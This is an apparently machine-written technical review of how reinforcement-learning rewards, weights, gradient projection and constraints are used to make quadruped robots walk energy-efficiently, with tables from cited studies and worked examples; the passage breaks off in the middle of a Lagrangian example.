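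A weight of 1 worked in all the team's experiments, including simulations of the larger ANYmal, but it does not suit every robot. Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a similar policy for the Unitree AlienGo in *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*. With a weight of only 0.5, the physical robot produced too little torque to hold itself up and sank into a crouch.

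### Choosing the gait separately from the joint movements

To avoid such failures, Issa and colleagues split the controller in two. Every half second, an upper policy sets 11 features of the gait, including step frequency, body height and the timing of the legs. A lower policy turns these settings into joint targets 50 times a second. Only the upper policy gets an energy reward, which is based on the one by Liang and colleagues. It also gets a share of the lower policy's reward, so a gait that saves energy but tracks the command badly does not increase its total reward.

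The team trained the lower policy first, then the upper policy with the lower one frozen, and finally retrained the lower one on the gaits the upper policy chose. They compared the result with three other controllers on a simulated Go1. One of these also uses a learned policy to set the gait, but moves the legs by model-predictive control. The figures are costs of transport based on mechanical power.

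| Commanded speed (m/s) | Two-level controller | Speed-adaptive energy term | Fixed trot | Learned gait, model-based legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 3.56 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 1.66 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.24 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| 2.0 to 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The two-level controller's cost of transport was on average 27.7% lower than that of the single policy with the speed-adaptive term. Below 0.5 m/s, however, it was a third higher, so the simpler single policy would be the better choice for a robot that mostly moves slowly around a room. Without the upper policy's energy term, the simulated AlienGo's cost of transport at 0.5 to 1 m/s on flat ground rose from 0.73 to 8.5. The physical AlienGo completed all 10 trials without a fall, but the team reports no energy measurements from them.

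*Real-Time Gait Adaptation for Quadrupeds using Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Kotecha, Nair and Kolathaya, 2025) describes a robot that plans its gait as it walks, using a learned copy of the reward that keeps running after training. At each step, the planner samples 500 short sequences of joint targets and leg timings. A learned model predicts how the robot would move and how much reward it would earn for matching its target speed, saving energy and moving smoothly. The planner refines the best 60 over six rounds, and the robot carries out the first action.

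They tested it on a simulated Go1 against policies that each used one fixed gait. The table gives the cost of transport at four commanded speeds, in m/s:

| Controller | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 1.09 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.16 |
| Pace, legs on the same side together | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| Bound, front and rear pairs | 1.55 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.28 |
| Pronk, all four legs together | 1.49 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
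| Gait chosen by the planner | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The abstract gives an average energy reduction of up to 36.48%, which matches the average saving against bounding, the most wasteful of the four gaits overall. The planner saved 15% to 21% compared with the best fixed gait at each speed.

Little of that saving can come from switching among the four gaits. A robot that always used whichever gait took the least energy would save nothing over trotting at 0.5 and 1 m/s, 3% at 1.5 m/s and 7% at 2 m/s. The rest must come from leg timings between those of the four gaits or from the planner's changes to the joint targets, and the comparison does not separate the two. The planner made about 330 decisions a second on a desktop graphics card, so a physical robot would have to carry a graphics processor, which also draws power.

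The most energy-efficient gait also differs between studies. At 1.5 m/s, the A1 trained by Fu and colleagues bounced and the Go1 trained by Liang and colleagues trotted, while pronking was the most energy-efficient fixed gait in the planner study. At low speeds, Liang and colleagues got a walk with one foot landing at a time, and Issa and colleagues got a pace. The gait that an energy term produces therefore depends on the robot, the other reward terms and the movements that the controller can produce, as well as on speed.

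### Rewarding legs that absorb impacts

A robot loses energy when its foot hits the ground hard, and its motors have to replace that energy. In *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot called Husky for holding its legs in positions that soften impacts.

Their measure compares the effective mass at the foot when the joints can give way with the effective mass when they are locked. If a foot lands with an effective mass of 10 kg when locked and 2 kg when free, the free joints remove 80% of the impulse. In three dimensions, both masses become matrices, $\Lambda_L$ for locked joints and $\Lambda$ for free ones, and the impact mitigation factor is

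$$\xi = \det(I - \Lambda\Lambda_L^{-1})$$

The factor $\xi$ measures how much of an impact the joints absorb, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The reward term is $-\log(1-\xi)$, which rises steeply as $\xi$ approaches 1. This term depends only on the robot's posture and doesn't include torque or power, so any energy saving is indirect.

Wang and colleagues added this term to a hand-written reward and to a reward with an adversarial motion prior based on dog recordings. The table shows the cost of transport without and with the term.

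| Ground and reward | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, motion prior | 1.63 → 1.33 | 1.22 → 1.08 | 1.06 → 1.03 |
| Flat, hand-written | 1.08 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.66 |
| Rough, motion prior | 1.49 → 1.38 | 1.24 → 0.99 | 1.323 → 1.322 |
| Rough, hand-written | 1.37 → 1.11 | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.56 → 0.54 |

The cost fell in all 12 comparisons, by anywhere from almost nothing to 20%. The abstract lists savings of up to 32%, but in the results that figure is a reduction in joint torque. The weight on the new term also varied from 0.15 to 10 between set-ups, so it needed retuning for each.

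In the same table, Husky used about 50% more energy with the motion prior at 1 m/s on flat ground, before the impact term was added, which is evidence that copying a dog doesn't always make a robot efficient. By contrast, Escontrela and colleagues found that the A1 used less energy with a motion prior than with hand-written terms. A dog's movements may be a poor fit for Husky because it has propellers at its knees.

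### Savings at the power supply

All the savings so far come from simulation. *Energy-Efficient Learning-Based Control of a Legged Robot in Multiple Gravity Environments* (Arm, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compares a simulated saving with one measured on a physical robot, the four-legged, 15.65 kg Magnecko. The team trained one policy with typical penalties on squared torque, joint acceleration and changes of target. They trained the other with a penalty on positive mechanical power plus winding heat instead of those three. Both policies walked at 0.4 m/s on flat ground.

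| Power | Usual penalties | Power penalty | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors, simulated | 66.6 W | 39.9 W | 40% |
| Motors, measured | 30.4 W | 23.4 W | 23% |
| Whole robot, measured | 107.4 W | 100.4 W | 7% |

The simulation correctly predicted which policy was better but overestimated both the power and the saving. The whole-robot figures include the 77 watts that Magnecko draws with all systems on and no motor torque. At 0.4 m/s, that standby power uses 193 joules per metre, while the better policy saves about 18. Walking faster might therefore extend the robot's range more than a better gait, as long as motor power does not rise too much.

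Arm and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the robot carrying its body higher. Straighter legs need less torque to carry the same weight, much as standing with straight knees tires a person less than standing with bent ones. A reward based only on mechanical power would not account for this advantage.

Ségas and colleagues found a larger saving on the Go2, although their aim was to keep its motors cool. The robot shuts down when any one motor reaches about 86 °C, so how the heat is distributed across the motors matters more than the total. With identical motors, a torque of 20 newton-metres at one joint produces the same total heat as 10 newton-metres at each of four joints, but all of that heat is generated in a single motor.

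A reward based on each motor's current temperature would hardly work. An extra 10 watts of heat warms a motor by only about half a degree in 20 seconds, the length of a typical training episode, though it would eventually warm it by about 20 degrees. Ségas and colleagues therefore calculate the temperature that each motor would settle at if the robot kept up its present gait, and they penalize mainly the hottest motors. The calculation uses squared torque and joint speed averaged over about one second. It also accounts for cooling by the air as the robot moves, based on the commanded speed instead of the actual speed so that the policy can't lower the penalty by running faster than told.

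Carrying a 5 kg load at a commanded speed of 1 m/s, the physical Go2 drew 142 watts from its battery with the new policy and 244 watts with a policy trained without the temperature term. Its cost of transport, including the power used by its electronics, fell from 1.24 to 0.71. The robot overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 km with the comparison policy, but with the new one it walked 10 km in 174 minutes and emptied the battery. On a factory circuit with stairs and ramps, which it walked without a load, energy use fell 34%, from 13.4 to 8.8 watt-hours per lap.

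These results come from single long runs rather than averages, and the comparison policy was easy to beat. In simulation, a version with a strong penalty on squared torque came much closer to the policy trained with the temperature term. With the 5 kg load, its hottest motor would settle at 80 °C, compared with 72 °C under the temperature term and 131 °C for the original. Nobody measured that version's battery use, so it is unknown how much of the saving requires a thermal model.

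Both teams added the energy or temperature penalty only after the policy had begun to master its task, which avoids rewarding a robot for standing still before it can walk. The Go2 still lost some accuracy along with the reduction in torque. At the weight the team chose, its speed error on simulated stairs was 18% to 19% higher than without the penalty. Raising the weight by 50% cooled the hottest motor by only a few more degrees and made tracking worse on rough ground and downhill slopes as well.

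## Choosing the weights

Designers usually choose the weight of each reward term by training a policy, watching how the robot moves and adjusting the weights. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee et al., 2019) estimates that this takes about two days for a policy that makes ANYmal walk, if the person understands both the task and the training method. The policy for getting up after a fall took about a week, largely because concerns such as hard impacts and fast-swinging legs were difficult to express as penalties. A designer can shorten the search by working out beforehand what each weight implies.

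### A weight is an exchange rate

Weights have units. If the tracking score is in points and power is in watts, the weight on power is in points per watt. This weight sets how much tracking score the robot should give up to save one watt.

With an energy weight of 0.005, for example, saving 20 watts adds 0.1 points to the reward. Under the bounded score for speed, a robot loses 0.1 points when it moves 0.16 m/s slower than commanded. A designer who picks this weight has therefore accepted a shortfall of 0.16 m/s as an even trade for saving 20 watts, perhaps without realizing it.

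A designer can also start from an acceptable trade and calculate the weight. If a shortfall of 0.1 m/s is acceptable only when it saves at least 15 watts, and that shortfall lowers the score by 0.039, the weight should be 0.039/15, or 0.0026 points per watt. The trade of 15 watts for 0.1 m/s holds only near the target speed, because the score does not fall in proportion to the shortfall. Slowing by a further 0.1 m/s loses another 0.109 points, and at the same weight the robot would have to save 42 more watts to make up for it.

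Only the ratios between weights affect which policy is best. Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every return by ten and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Hwangbo and colleagues used this to choose one fewer weight, fixing the penalty for ending an episode early at 1 and tuning the other penalties around it.

### Putting the terms on a common scale

These exchange rates are hard to see in published weights because the reward terms have different scales. Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Unitree Go2 to carry a stack of two loose boxes. The table applies five of their weights to the 15 kg robot, assuming the usual reward formulas and plausible values for a steady walk.

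| Term | Weight | Assumed value | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | 1.5 | 0.85 (error of 0.2 m/s) | 1.28 |
| Squared vertical speed | −2 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Squared torque, all joints | −0.0002 | 300 | −0.06 |
| Squared joint acceleration | −0.00000025 | 200,000 | −0.05 |
| Joint power | −0.00002 | 100 W | −0.002 |

Two of the three smallest weights produce penalties about as large as the one on vertical speed. The third, on joint power, has a negligible effect. A robot that slowed from 1 m/s to 0.9 m/s would lose 0.059 points of tracking reward and would have to cut joint power by 2,900 watts to recover them. If this robot walks economically, it is because of the penalty on squared torque.

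To put the terms on a common scale, the designer can run a policy that already walks acceptably, record each raw quantity and divide it by how much it typically varies. This works better than dividing by the average, because the average includes constant amounts, such as the power drawn by the electronics, that cancel when the designer compares two gaits.

Suppose acceptable gaits for the 15 kg robot draw between 110 and 150 watts. Dividing power by this 40-watt range makes the energy weight easier to interpret. With a weight of 0.2, a gait that draws 150 watts loses 0.2 points more than one that draws 110 watts. The equivalent weight on unscaled power is 0.005 points per watt.

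A one-off penalty also needs to be converted to a per-step equivalent. With a discount factor of 0.99, a single penalty of 150 counts as much as losing 1.5 points at every step from then on.

Namura and colleagues automated part of the scaling. They sorted their terms into two groups, one for movement and one for keeping the boxes in place, and divided each group's reward by a running estimate of its spread. The 17 movement terms still depend on weights set by hand. A running estimate also changes, during training, how much each unit of a term counts. If the gaits the policy tries start to differ by 20 watts instead of 40, each watt counts twice as much at the same nominal weight. A fixed scale is easier to interpret, though the designer may have to measure it again after a large change to the robot or the task.

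### Three behaviours and a missing compromise

A common scale doesn't guarantee that some weight will produce the behaviour the designer wants. Suppose the 15 kg robot is under a command of 1 m/s and can do one of three things:

| Behaviour | Power | Bounded score | Minus the squared speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 20 W | 0.02 | −1.00 |
| Crawling at 0.5 m/s | 80 W | 0.37 | −0.25 |
| Walking at 1 m/s | 150 W | 1.00 | 0.00 |

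The reward is the score minus the weight times the power. With the bounded score, walking beats standing as long as

$$1.00 - 150w > 0.02 - 20w$$

which holds for weights $w$ below 0.98/130, or about 0.0075. Above that, standing has the higher reward. Crawling beats standing only below 0.0058 and beats walking only above 0.009, so no weight makes it the best of the three.

If the squared error replaces the bounded score, crawling earns the highest reward at weights between 0.0036 and 0.0125. Walking earns the most below that range, and standing earns the most above it. The table gives the rewards at four weights.

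| Weight | Standing, bounded | Crawling, bounded | Walking, bounded | Standing, squared | Crawling, squared | Walking, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.70 | −1.04 | −0.41 | −0.30 |
| 0.006 | −0.10 | −0.11 | 0.10 | −1.12 | −0.73 | −0.90 |
| 0.008 | −0.14 | −0.27 | −0.20 | −1.16 | −0.89 | −1.20 |
| 0.014 | −0.26 | −0.75 | −1.10 | −1.28 | −1.37 | −2.10 |

A real robot can also choose speeds in between. If its power in watts is $20 + 110v + 20v^2$ at speed $v$, which fits all three behaviours, the speeds with the highest reward are:

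| Weight | Best speed, bounded score | Best speed, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.96 m/s | 0.86 m/s |
| 0.005 | 0.91 m/s | 0.66 m/s |
| 0.008 | 0.84 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| 0.010 | 0 | 0.38 m/s |
| 0.020 | 0 | 0 |

With the squared error, the best speed falls smoothly to zero as the weight rises. With the bounded score, it falls to about 0.83 m/s at a weight of 0.0083 and then drops straight to zero. A designer who raises the weight in small steps would see modest energy savings at first, and then the robot would stop moving.

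### Why a weighted sum skips some compromises

Among the three behaviours, a higher score always takes more power, so none is worse than another on both objectives. All three therefore lie on the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Crawling is still unreachable with the bounded score because of its position on that front.

Crawling uses 80 watts and scores 0.37. A robot that walked 46% of the time and stood still for the other 54% would also average 80 watts, but it would score 0.47. On a graph of score against power, crawling therefore lies below the straight line from standing to walking.

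The same percentages show that crawling can't earn the highest reward at any weight. Adding 54% of standing's reward to 46% of walking's gives $0.47 - 80w$, which is 0.10 more than crawling's $0.37 - 80w$. This sum is an average of the two rewards, so it can't exceed the larger one, and at least one of standing and walking must beat crawling by 0.10 or more.

In general, a weighted sum reaches only policies on the convex hull of the Pareto front, the outline of a string pulled tight around the points. No linear weighting favours a policy in a concave part of the front, a limit that Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) call well known in *Scalar reward is not enough*.

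Adjusting this weight can't make the robot move slowly and steadily, which is a problem for someone who wants that compromise when the battery is low. Missing the compromise does no harm if nobody wants it, and a person who asked for 1 m/s may have no use for a crawl.

The designer can make crawling the best choice by changing the shape of the score. With the wider tracking curve, which uses 1 in place of 0.25, crawling scores 0.78, standing scores 0.37 and walking still scores 1. Crawling then has the highest reward at weights between 0.0032 and 0.0068. If the robot's user knows the desired speed in advance, commanding 0.5 m/s is simpler still. The designer can also set a power limit and let training adjust the weight automatically.

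### Saving only the energy that the task can spare

A penalty weight that works for one task can be too large for another. In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues trained a simulated dog with a penalty on the sum of its joint torques. When the dog had to run, weights of 0.001 and 0.01 gave about the same task reward as no penalty, but at 0.1 it crawled. That weight worked well when the dog had to walk. For a simulated humanoid that had to sit down, 0.01 and 0.1 gave equally good results.

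Peri and colleagues give the task priority over energy savings instead of assigning energy use a weight. Their method, PEGrad, modifies the training update rather than the reward function, and saves energy only in ways that should leave the task reward unchanged.

A policy network has thousands of adjustable parameters. At each update, the training algorithm computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction to change them. Normally it computes one gradient for the whole weighted sum. PEGrad uses two networks to predict future task reward and future energy use separately, and computes a gradient from each: $g_R$, which improves the task reward, and $g_E$, which lowers energy use.

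Some of $g_E$ usually points along $g_R$ or directly against it, and following that part would change the task reward. PEGrad subtracts it:

$$g_{E\perp} = g_E - \frac{g_R\cdot g_E}{g_R\cdot g_R}\,g_R$$

The remaining energy gradient is perpendicular to $g_R$. If it is longer than $g_R$, PEGrad shortens it to the same length so that energy saving can't dominate the update. PEGrad then adds it to $g_R$ and passes the sum to the usual training algorithm.

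Suppose there are only two parameters, with $g_R = (1, 2)$ and $g_E = (3, -4)$. Their dot product is $3 - 8 = -5$, so the two aims conflict. Adding the gradients gives $(4, -2)$, whose dot product with $g_R$ is zero, so the task would make no progress.

PEGrad divides $g_E\cdot g_R = -5$ by $g_R\cdot g_R = 5$ to get −1. Subtracting $-1\times(1, 2)$ from $g_E$ leaves $(4, -2)$, which is twice as long as $g_R$, so PEGrad halves it to $(2, -1)$. The update is $(1, 2) + (2, -1) = (3, 1)$. Its product with $g_R$ is 5, the same as the task gradient alone would give, and its product with $g_E$ is also 5, so energy use falls as well.

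Peri and colleagues tested PEGrad on ten simulated tasks with a dog, a simpler four-legged robot and a humanoid, using three training runs for each. They report a 64% reduction in energy use with comparable task performance, although they call this figure an average in the introduction and a maximum in the conclusion. It measures summed torque rather than battery energy, and the comparison policy had no energy penalty on most tasks. A fixed weight also saves energy against that baseline. The comparison with fixed weights is more informative. On four of the six tasks with four-legged bodies, PEGrad found a better combination of task reward and torque than any of the fixed weights did.

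An older method, adapted for comparison, removes the conflicting part only when the task and energy gradients conflict, and it doesn't limit the length of the energy gradient. It lost much of the task reward on several four-legged tasks, and on all four humanoid tasks the robot saved energy by falling over. Peri and colleagues suspect that the missing length limit caused these failures. If they are right, rescaling the energy gradient matters as much as subtracting the conflicting part.

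They also tested PEGrad on a physical Go2 against Unitree's own controller and against a policy with a hand-tuned torque penalty. Both learned policies used an adversarial motion prior. The table shows how much more or less current each one drew from the battery than Unitree's controller.

| Test | Hand-tuned penalty | PEGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | −41% | −37% |
| Walking on a rubber mat | +9% | −13% |
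| Walking on concrete | +27% | −4% |
| Walking on grass | −4% | −12% |

PEGrad drew 20% less current than the hand-tuned policy when walking on the mat, but had no such advantage when standing. A policy trained with no torque penalty made such large jumps that the team left it out of the walking test. The walking comparison has weaknesses. The mat course was only 3.7 m long, the outdoor figures average two trials, and outdoors the policy sometimes walked more slowly than commanded, which by itself can lower the current. The hand-tuned policy's reward penalised squared torque, while the paper defines PEGrad's energy measure as summed torque, so the difference in current may not come from the projection alone.

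PEGrad's guarantee relies on a first-order approximation, in which the task reward is linear near the current parameters and a step perpendicular to its gradient leaves it unchanged. The real reward surface curves, so a step of any noticeable size can still lower the task reward. The next task gradient then pulls the policy back, which may be why the method works in practice. Random error in the estimated gradients also weakens the guarantee, as does a standard optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter separately and so changes the direction of the step.

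PEGrad also protects only what the task reward measures. When Peri and colleagues replaced the motion prior with hand-written style terms, one policy stood as tall as it could to reduce torque and then had to take short, rapid steps. Another policy, trained without any style reward, walked on two legs and dragged the other two. The team suggests ranking all the objectives and projecting each one against those above it, but has not tested this.

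A strict ranking of objectives also rules out trade-offs that many people would accept. For example, PEGrad is designed not to let a robot walk 2% slower, even if that would save 30% of the energy. A designer who wants that trade-off has to set a weight for energy relative to speed.

### Raising the penalties gradually

Even the right weights can fail if they apply from the first training update. Hwangbo and colleagues found that weak penalties on joint torque and speed made the ANYmal robot move unnaturally, while strong ones made it stand still. They attribute the standing still to a local optimum, where movement is so heavily penalized that standing earns more reward than any similar behavior.

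With the bounded score and a weight of 0.007, the reward is −0.05 for walking, −0.12 for standing and −0.19 for crawling. Walking gets the highest reward, but a robot that can only stand has to go through slower, clumsier movement before it learns to walk. That movement gets a lower reward than standing, so training discourages the first attempts.

At 30% of that weight, the rewards are −0.02 for standing, 0.20 for crawling and 0.69 for walking. Every increase in speed now pays. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore multiplied all costs except those for the task itself by a factor that starts at 0.3 and rises towards 1:

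$$k_{j+1} = k_j^{\,0.997}$$

where $j$ counts the training updates. The factor reaches 0.41 after 100 updates, 0.76 after 500 and 0.90 after about 810. They strengthened the random disturbances on the same schedule.

The starting value has to be low enough to keep the robot from standing still, which a designer can check within the first hundred updates. The exponent should bring the factor to 0.9 or more by the end of training. In the example, crawling becomes worse than standing at a factor of 0.83, after about 630 updates. By then, the robot should have learned to walk and no longer need crawling as an intermediate step.

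On the physical ANYmal, the resulting policy followed its commands more accurately than the best earlier controller and used 78 watts of mechanical power instead of 97. That comparison tests the whole method, including an unusually accurate model of the motors, so it doesn't show how much the schedule contributed.

A schedule based on the number of updates raises the penalties whether or not the robot has learned anything. *GeCCo* (2025), which trains legged robots to place their feet on a sequence of targets, ties the penalties to skill instead. It multiplies them by zero at first and then by 0.25 times the robot's difficulty level. The level goes up when the robot completes at least 10 stages in an episode and down when it completes fewer than 5, so the penalties shrink again if training goes badly.

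With either kind of schedule, the designer must still choose the final weights, and the schedule can hide a bad choice. At a weight of 0.008, standing earns more than walking, but crawling earns less than either, so a robot that already walks could keep walking, while one trained from scratch at that weight would stand. The walk may disappear if the designer later retrains the policy from random parameters without the schedule.

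### Choosing the trade-off after training

A robot using a policy trained with fixed weights always makes the same trade-off, but its owner might want it to work quickly when the battery is full and save energy when it is low. Training a separate policy for every setting soon becomes impractical, because five weights with five possible values each give 3,125 combinations.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids this by keeping the rewards separate during training and making the weights an input. The 15 kg robot could receive weights of 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for energy, along with its usual sensor readings, and move accordingly. During training, it would practise with many pairs of weights.

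*MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) feeds the weights to a hypernetwork, a second network that outputs all the parameters of a policy network for that trade-off. In each training cycle, the algorithm draws a handful of weight lists at random, adds extreme ones that give a single objective all the weight, and has many simulated robots try each. For each objective, it then calculates how much better or worse each action turned out than predicted, and it bases the update on the weighted sum of these differences. Janwani and colleagues often got better results from a few trade-offs, each tried by many robots, than from thousands tried once, perhaps because averaging reduces the noise.

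On five simulated benchmark bodies, the algorithm was 26 to 271 times faster than an older CPU-based method at reaching the same quality. It was up to 19 times faster than AMOR, which also uses GPUs. Quality here means hypervolume, the volume of objective space where at least one of the policies found is as good or better on every objective. AMOR was faster on the simplest body, a two-legged cheetah that trades speed against energy, taking 54 seconds to the algorithm's 144.

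The larger demonstration used a simulated humanoid called BRUCE and six objectives: following the commanded body motion, following reference joint angles, swinging the arms, keeping the arms rigid, saving energy and moving smoothly. Training took 2 hours and 11 minutes. Janwani and colleagues then compared 30,720 trade-offs from the single trained network and found that the robot walked faster and more efficiently when it swung its arms than when it kept them rigid. A designer who had fixed the weight on arm movement in advance might have missed this difference. The team did not run these policies on the physical robot.

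The method still combines the objectives in a weighted sum, so it finds only convex fronts, which Janwani and colleagues list as a limitation. The 15 kg robot would have the same gap as before. If someone slowly turned its dial from speed to economy, the robot would slow down slightly and then stop.

A person doesn't have to adjust the weights. Namura and colleagues first trained a policy that works with any split of weight between movement and keeping the boxes in place, choosing a new split at random for each episode. They also had to change how training raises the difficulty of the terrain, because a robot trained to protect its boxes covers less ground and would appear to be learning slowly. Their measure of progress weights distance and payload in the same proportions as the reward. A robot that finishes the course but drops a box 30% of the way along moves to harder terrain if the payload's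 weight is 0.1, and to easier terrain if it is 0.9.

They then froze this policy and trained a small second network to choose the weights while the robot walks. This network updates the weights every 0.08 seconds using the robot's ordinary sensors, without sensors on the boxes. In a test with a 44% slope, the weight given to the payload was about 0.95 while the Go2 stood still, 0.5 to 0.7 on flat ground, 0.8 on the way up and 0.9 on the way down.

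The comparison policy used fixed weights. On the physical Go2, each system made 10 attempts at each of eight tasks, and each task paired one of two slopes or two steps with a stack of two or three boxes. The system with adjustable weights succeeded in 68 of 80 attempts (85%), compared with 54 of 80 (67.5%) for the system with fixed weights. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the 20 cm step, however, the system with adjustable weights did no better than the one with fixed weights when carrying two boxes, and slightly worse with three.

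It is less clear that changing the weights during the walk caused the improvement. In simulation, Namura and colleagues also searched for the best constant weights for each terrain and number of boxes. The robot succeeded 73.8% of the time on average with those weights, compared with 69.9% when the network adjusted them. The adjustable system does save the designer that search. Its first training stage used twice as many simulated robots as the comparison policy, but one training run covered the range of compromises that took four runs with fixed weights.

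The energy terms are all in the movement group, so this Go2 can't trade speed for battery life. Namura and colleagues expect training to become much harder with four or more groups. The work on BRUCE, which used six objectives, suggests that such training is possible in simulation, at least when the robot starts from a library of ready-made gaits.

Sometimes designers decide they want a different compromise only after training. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, start with policies that were each trained for one objective, such as speed or energy saving. They also use the recorded experience from each policy and the networks that estimate how good an action is for that policy's objective. They then train a new policy to imitate the recorded actions, with more emphasis on those that score higher on a weighted mix of the estimates.

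Suppose an action is worth +2 for speed and −1 for energy. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the weighted sum is +1, and the action counts 2.7 times as much as a neutral one. With weights of 0.28 and 0.96, the sum is −0.4, and it counts 0.67 times as much. Because the method reuses old recordings, it needs very little new simulation. The abstract implies a 100,000-fold reduction compared with established methods, but the introduction gives up to 1,000-fold, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. The tests covered five simulated benchmarks and no physical robot.

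Few users will want to type in weights. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that accepts either numerical weights or a phrase such as "run economically". They trained it on recordings from six simulated tasks and used fixed templates to generate the phrases from the weights, so the phrases carry no more information than the weights. The policy has not learned how much speed a particular person would give up when asking for economy.

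### Whether one number is enough

Whether a designer should keep objectives separate at all is part of a wider dispute. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, meaning a single number at each step. In their view, that number can combine several goals by weight, balance sooner against later gains in different ways, and express a taste for risk or a dislike of it. They count multi-objective learning as a special case, and argue that methods for special cases don't usually generalise, while a solution to the general problem also solves the special cases.

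Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is just a list of rewards with one entry, so a method for lists also handles single rewards, but not the reverse. Besides the gap in concave fronts, they point to strict priorities, which no single number can represent. They also argue that a system that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when its goals change, whereas one that has received only the total has no such knowledge to use. They add that animals have to deal with pain at once but can put off hunger for hours. Finally, they consider a single reward an unacceptable safety risk in highly capable general AI, a claim that experiments on walking robots do not test.

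The objection about concave fronts applies only to weighted sums of fixed terms, and a robot designer can change the terms. Widening the tracking curve, for example, made crawling the best choice while keeping the reward a single number. But it is hard to know which change to make before seeing the available compromises.

The objection about strict priorities holds in theory, but a designer can almost achieve a strict priority with a very small weight. If differences in tracking score below 0.001 don't matter and power never varies by more than 200 watts, a weight of 0.000005 points per watt ensures that energy decides only between policies whose tracking is effectively equal. But a saving of 40 watts would then earn only 0.0002 points per step, which random variation in training would easily drown out, so the weight would be nearly useless for learning. PEGrad avoids this problem because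 it uses a separate gradient for energy, whose length does not depend on such a tiny weight.

The argument about changing goals matters most in practice. A policy trained on a single reward can still use less energy as the battery drains, if it receives the charge level as input and its designer wrote that preference into the reward formula. Unlike that policy, one that takes the weights as input can respond to preferences its designer did not foresee, as long as it was trained with similar weights.

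Namura and colleagues combined the two approaches. They kept two rewards separate when training their adjustable policy, but trained the network that sets the policy's weights to maximise a single sum of the terms for speed tracking and payload stability.

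## Replacing weights with constraints

A weight sets the penalty for using power, but the designer learns how much power the robot draws only after training it. The designer often knows the acceptable amount beforehand. If the 15 kg robot has a 400 watt-hour battery that has to last four hours, it can draw at most 100 watts on average. With a constraint, the designer specifies this limit and the training algorithm sets the size of the penalty.

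### Limits on averages and limits on events

The formal version of this problem is a constrained Markov decision process, in which each time step produces one or more costs as well as a reward. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k\ \text{ for every } k$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_{C_k}$ is the expected discounted sum of cost $k$, and $d_k$ is its limit. Designers usually think in averages rather than discounted sums, so *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) converts a limit of $D$ per step into $d = D/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, an average limit of 100 watts becomes a limit of 10,000 on the discounted sum.

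To limit the average of a quantity such as power, the designer uses the quantity itself as the cost. To limit how often an event happens, the designer sets the cost to 1 at each step where it happens and 0 at all others, so the average cost is the event's probability. A robot that draws 60 watts for 90% of the time and 400 watts for the other 10% averages 94 watts, which meets a 100-watt limit on the average but would break a rule that power may exceed 200 watts in at most 2.5% of steps.

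Kim and colleagues limit the probability of events that the robot should avoid at every step, such as exceeding a motor's maximum torque. They limit the average of quantities that cannot always be zero, such as the speed of a planted foot on slippery ground.

How a cost counts violations affects what its limit allows. For joint angles, Kim and colleagues add 1/12 to the cost for each of the 12 joints that is out of range, and they limit the average cost to 0.025. One joint could therefore be out of range 30% of the time, as long as the other 11 never were.

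### A weight that training adjusts

The Lagrangian method subtracts a multiple of the amount by which the policy exceeds its limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The multiple $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is zero or positive. Suppose an opponent chooses $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can push $L$ towards minus infinity by raising $\lambda$. If the policy stays below the limit, the bracket is negative, so the opponent's best choice is $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $J_R$. The policy with the highest $L$ against this opponent therefore has the highest $J_R$ of any policy that respects the limit.

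Training approximates this contest by alternating between the policy and the multiplier. While $\lambda$ is fixed, $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so improving the policy is ordinary training on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The multiplier works exactly like a weight. The algorithm then raises it if the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it if there is room to spare:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

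where $\beta$ is a step size.

A simple test uses the robot that can stand at 20 watts, crawl at 80 or walk at 150. It uses the bounded score for speed, a limit of 100 watts, a step size of 0.00001, and averages per step instead of discounted sums. It also assumes that training finds the best behaviour for the current multiplier before each update.

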